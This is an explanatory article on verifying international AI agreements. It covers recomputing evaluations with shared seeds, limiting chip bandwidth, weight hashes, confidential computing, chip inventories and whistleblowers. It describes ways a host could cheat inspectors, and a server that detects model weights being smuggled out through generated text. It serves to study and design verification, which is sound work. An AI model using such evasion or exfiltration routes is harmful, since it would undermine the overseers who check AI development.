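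Exact comparison is difficult because a model chooses each token partly at random, and different chips round numbers slightly differently. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the host and the inspectors use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The answer is then almost fixed, so inspectors can tell small rounding differences from those caused by a different model or a faulty program.

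A host might also exaggerate how much work it did. It could run an evaluation once, claim to have run it a hundred times, and use the computing time for the other 99 runs for training. Inspectors cannot just ban repetition, since evaluators have good reasons for it, as when the UK AI Security Institute ran one test 43 times. Inspectors could instead supply a new seed for each run. The host would then have to produce a different set of answers every time, which would use up the computing it claimed.

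Baker and colleagues would check declared training in much the same way, by repeating randomly chosen stretches between saved versions of the model. One defence against fake records is to make the host use the training data in a random order, which stops it from arranging the data to produce a result chosen in advance. This does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data, so the type of training that most resembles evaluation is also one of the hardest to verify.

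Recomputation also covers only the work in the records, so it would miss any unrecorded training on the transcripts.

### Limiting communication between chips

Chips that train a large model together have to combine their results at every step. For the example model, one full set of weight changes is 400 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while all the text in the evaluation is only 40 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of chips just big enough to run a model, and only slow connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart have explored using outside network equipment to enforce limits like these, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

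Such a limit would make it much harder to train a large model from scratch, while most evaluations could continue. It would restrict fine-tuning less. A group of eight chips could still train a smaller model, or fine-tune a large one using low-rank adaptation. At the rate assumed earlier, the group would take about five weeks to perform 10²² operations. Developers are also getting better at splitting training among distant data centres, so a limit that works today may later be too loose.

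Inspectors could also record the traffic instead of restricting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a gateway that would capture everything going in and out of a group of chips for later checking. The design is still schematic and is meant to show whether the declarations are true. Others would have to decide whether the declared work is allowed. Recording the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect this to require redesigning some of the hardware.

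### Checking that the weights are unchanged

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight in a model's file produces a completely different code. The host could give inspectors the hash before an evaluation and let them calculate it again afterwards. If the codes matched, the file would be the same.

The host could copy the model, train the copy and present the original. With low-rank adaptation, it would not need a full copy, because the changes go into a separate, much smaller file. A host could similarly substitute a clean vessel for a used one, but a model is far easier to duplicate than a steel chamber.

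The hash is more useful if inspectors also recompute the answers using the model with that hash, because they can then confirm which model took the test. This would expose a host that tested a harmless model but declared a dangerous one, or the reverse.

Chips might eventually record AI work automatically. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each result, identifying the model, program and data that produced it. If evaluators had permission to fine-tune a model, the certificates could record every altered version, but they could not prove that the laboratory later deleted all those versions.

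The certificates would be only as reliable as the chips. Researchers working alone on small budgets have several times broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's relevant technologies. The United States and China would also have to worry that the other side's manufacturers had built in secret weaknesses.

### Getting a yes or no without seeing the model

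Inspectors can't recompute anything without access to the weights and prompts, which are what a host most wants to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, says a good system would show one side that the other was following the rules without revealing either side's most important secrets.

Baker and colleagues propose doing the checks on a small, separate group of computers that both sides help guard. The inspectors supply the computers and make sure nobody tampers with them. The host controls everything that leaves the room, including signals and storage devices. Both sides study the checking program in advance. The host then loads its model, prompts and records, and the program recomputes a random sample. The only output is "pass" or "fail", which is a single bit of information, compared with more than three trillion bits in the example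 model's weights.

The program could report whether the sampled answers came from the declared model, or whether the host had accounted for at least 95 percent of its computing. Someone would have to decide beforehand how large a discrepancy would count as a failure, since even honest records would never match perfectly.

Some chips already offer a version of this called confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the data encrypted and lets only an approved program use it. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. Baker and colleagues nevertheless expect a determined attacker could break into current versions. The pilot involved a company and a friendly government, which is a much easier test than the United States checking China.

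Letting observers read some of the model's answers would create another risk, because someone could hide pieces of the weights in the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate server that recalculates the answers and flags any that the model was unlikely to have produced. For one open-weight model, this left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic usable for smuggling out weights. A thief who could otherwise take a one-terabyte model in about a day would then need more than 200 days.

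Programs for recomputing answers already work on real models, but the power detectors have mostly been tested on single chips or simulated data. Nobody appears to have tested them together in a working data centre against a host that was trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts will be able to get around the technical methods until there has been much more research. The Oxford Martin group argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that starting this research now would reduce the costs and security concerns of a later agreement.

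### Undeclared computing

None of these methods would detect work in a hidden data centre, much as inspections of declared vessels would not detect an experiment in an undeclared tunnel. Inspectors would therefore want an inventory of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, using identification marks that are hard to copy and visits to confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are.

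The number of chips makes this difficult. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If a thousand out of two million were missing, inspectors would have to check about 6,000 at random to have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one missing chip. Even then, the owner might say that the chip had broken. At the rate assumed earlier, those thousand chips could reach the draft treaty's limit for new models in about a month.

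An inventory would also have to include chips that companies bought before the agreement, and the history of those chips may be hard to reconstruct. It would only count the chips, not show what they were doing, so inspectors would still need the other methods at every declared site.

Computing does not shake the ground, so no equivalent of a seismic station could count hidden jobs. Satellites can photograph large buildings and detect the heat they give off, but a host could put its chips underground, under water or in an ordinary-looking warehouse, or spread them over many small sites.

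People may be the best source of evidence about whether AI work is evaluation or development. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, all of which governments could start using without new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Keeping that many people quiet would be hard, although the number may fall as AI does more of the work.

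Much smaller teams can fine-tune a model. The evaluator's 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations would take one eight-chip machine about ten hours, and one or two people could run it. A satellite would probably miss that machine, and so would an inventory that exempted small owners.
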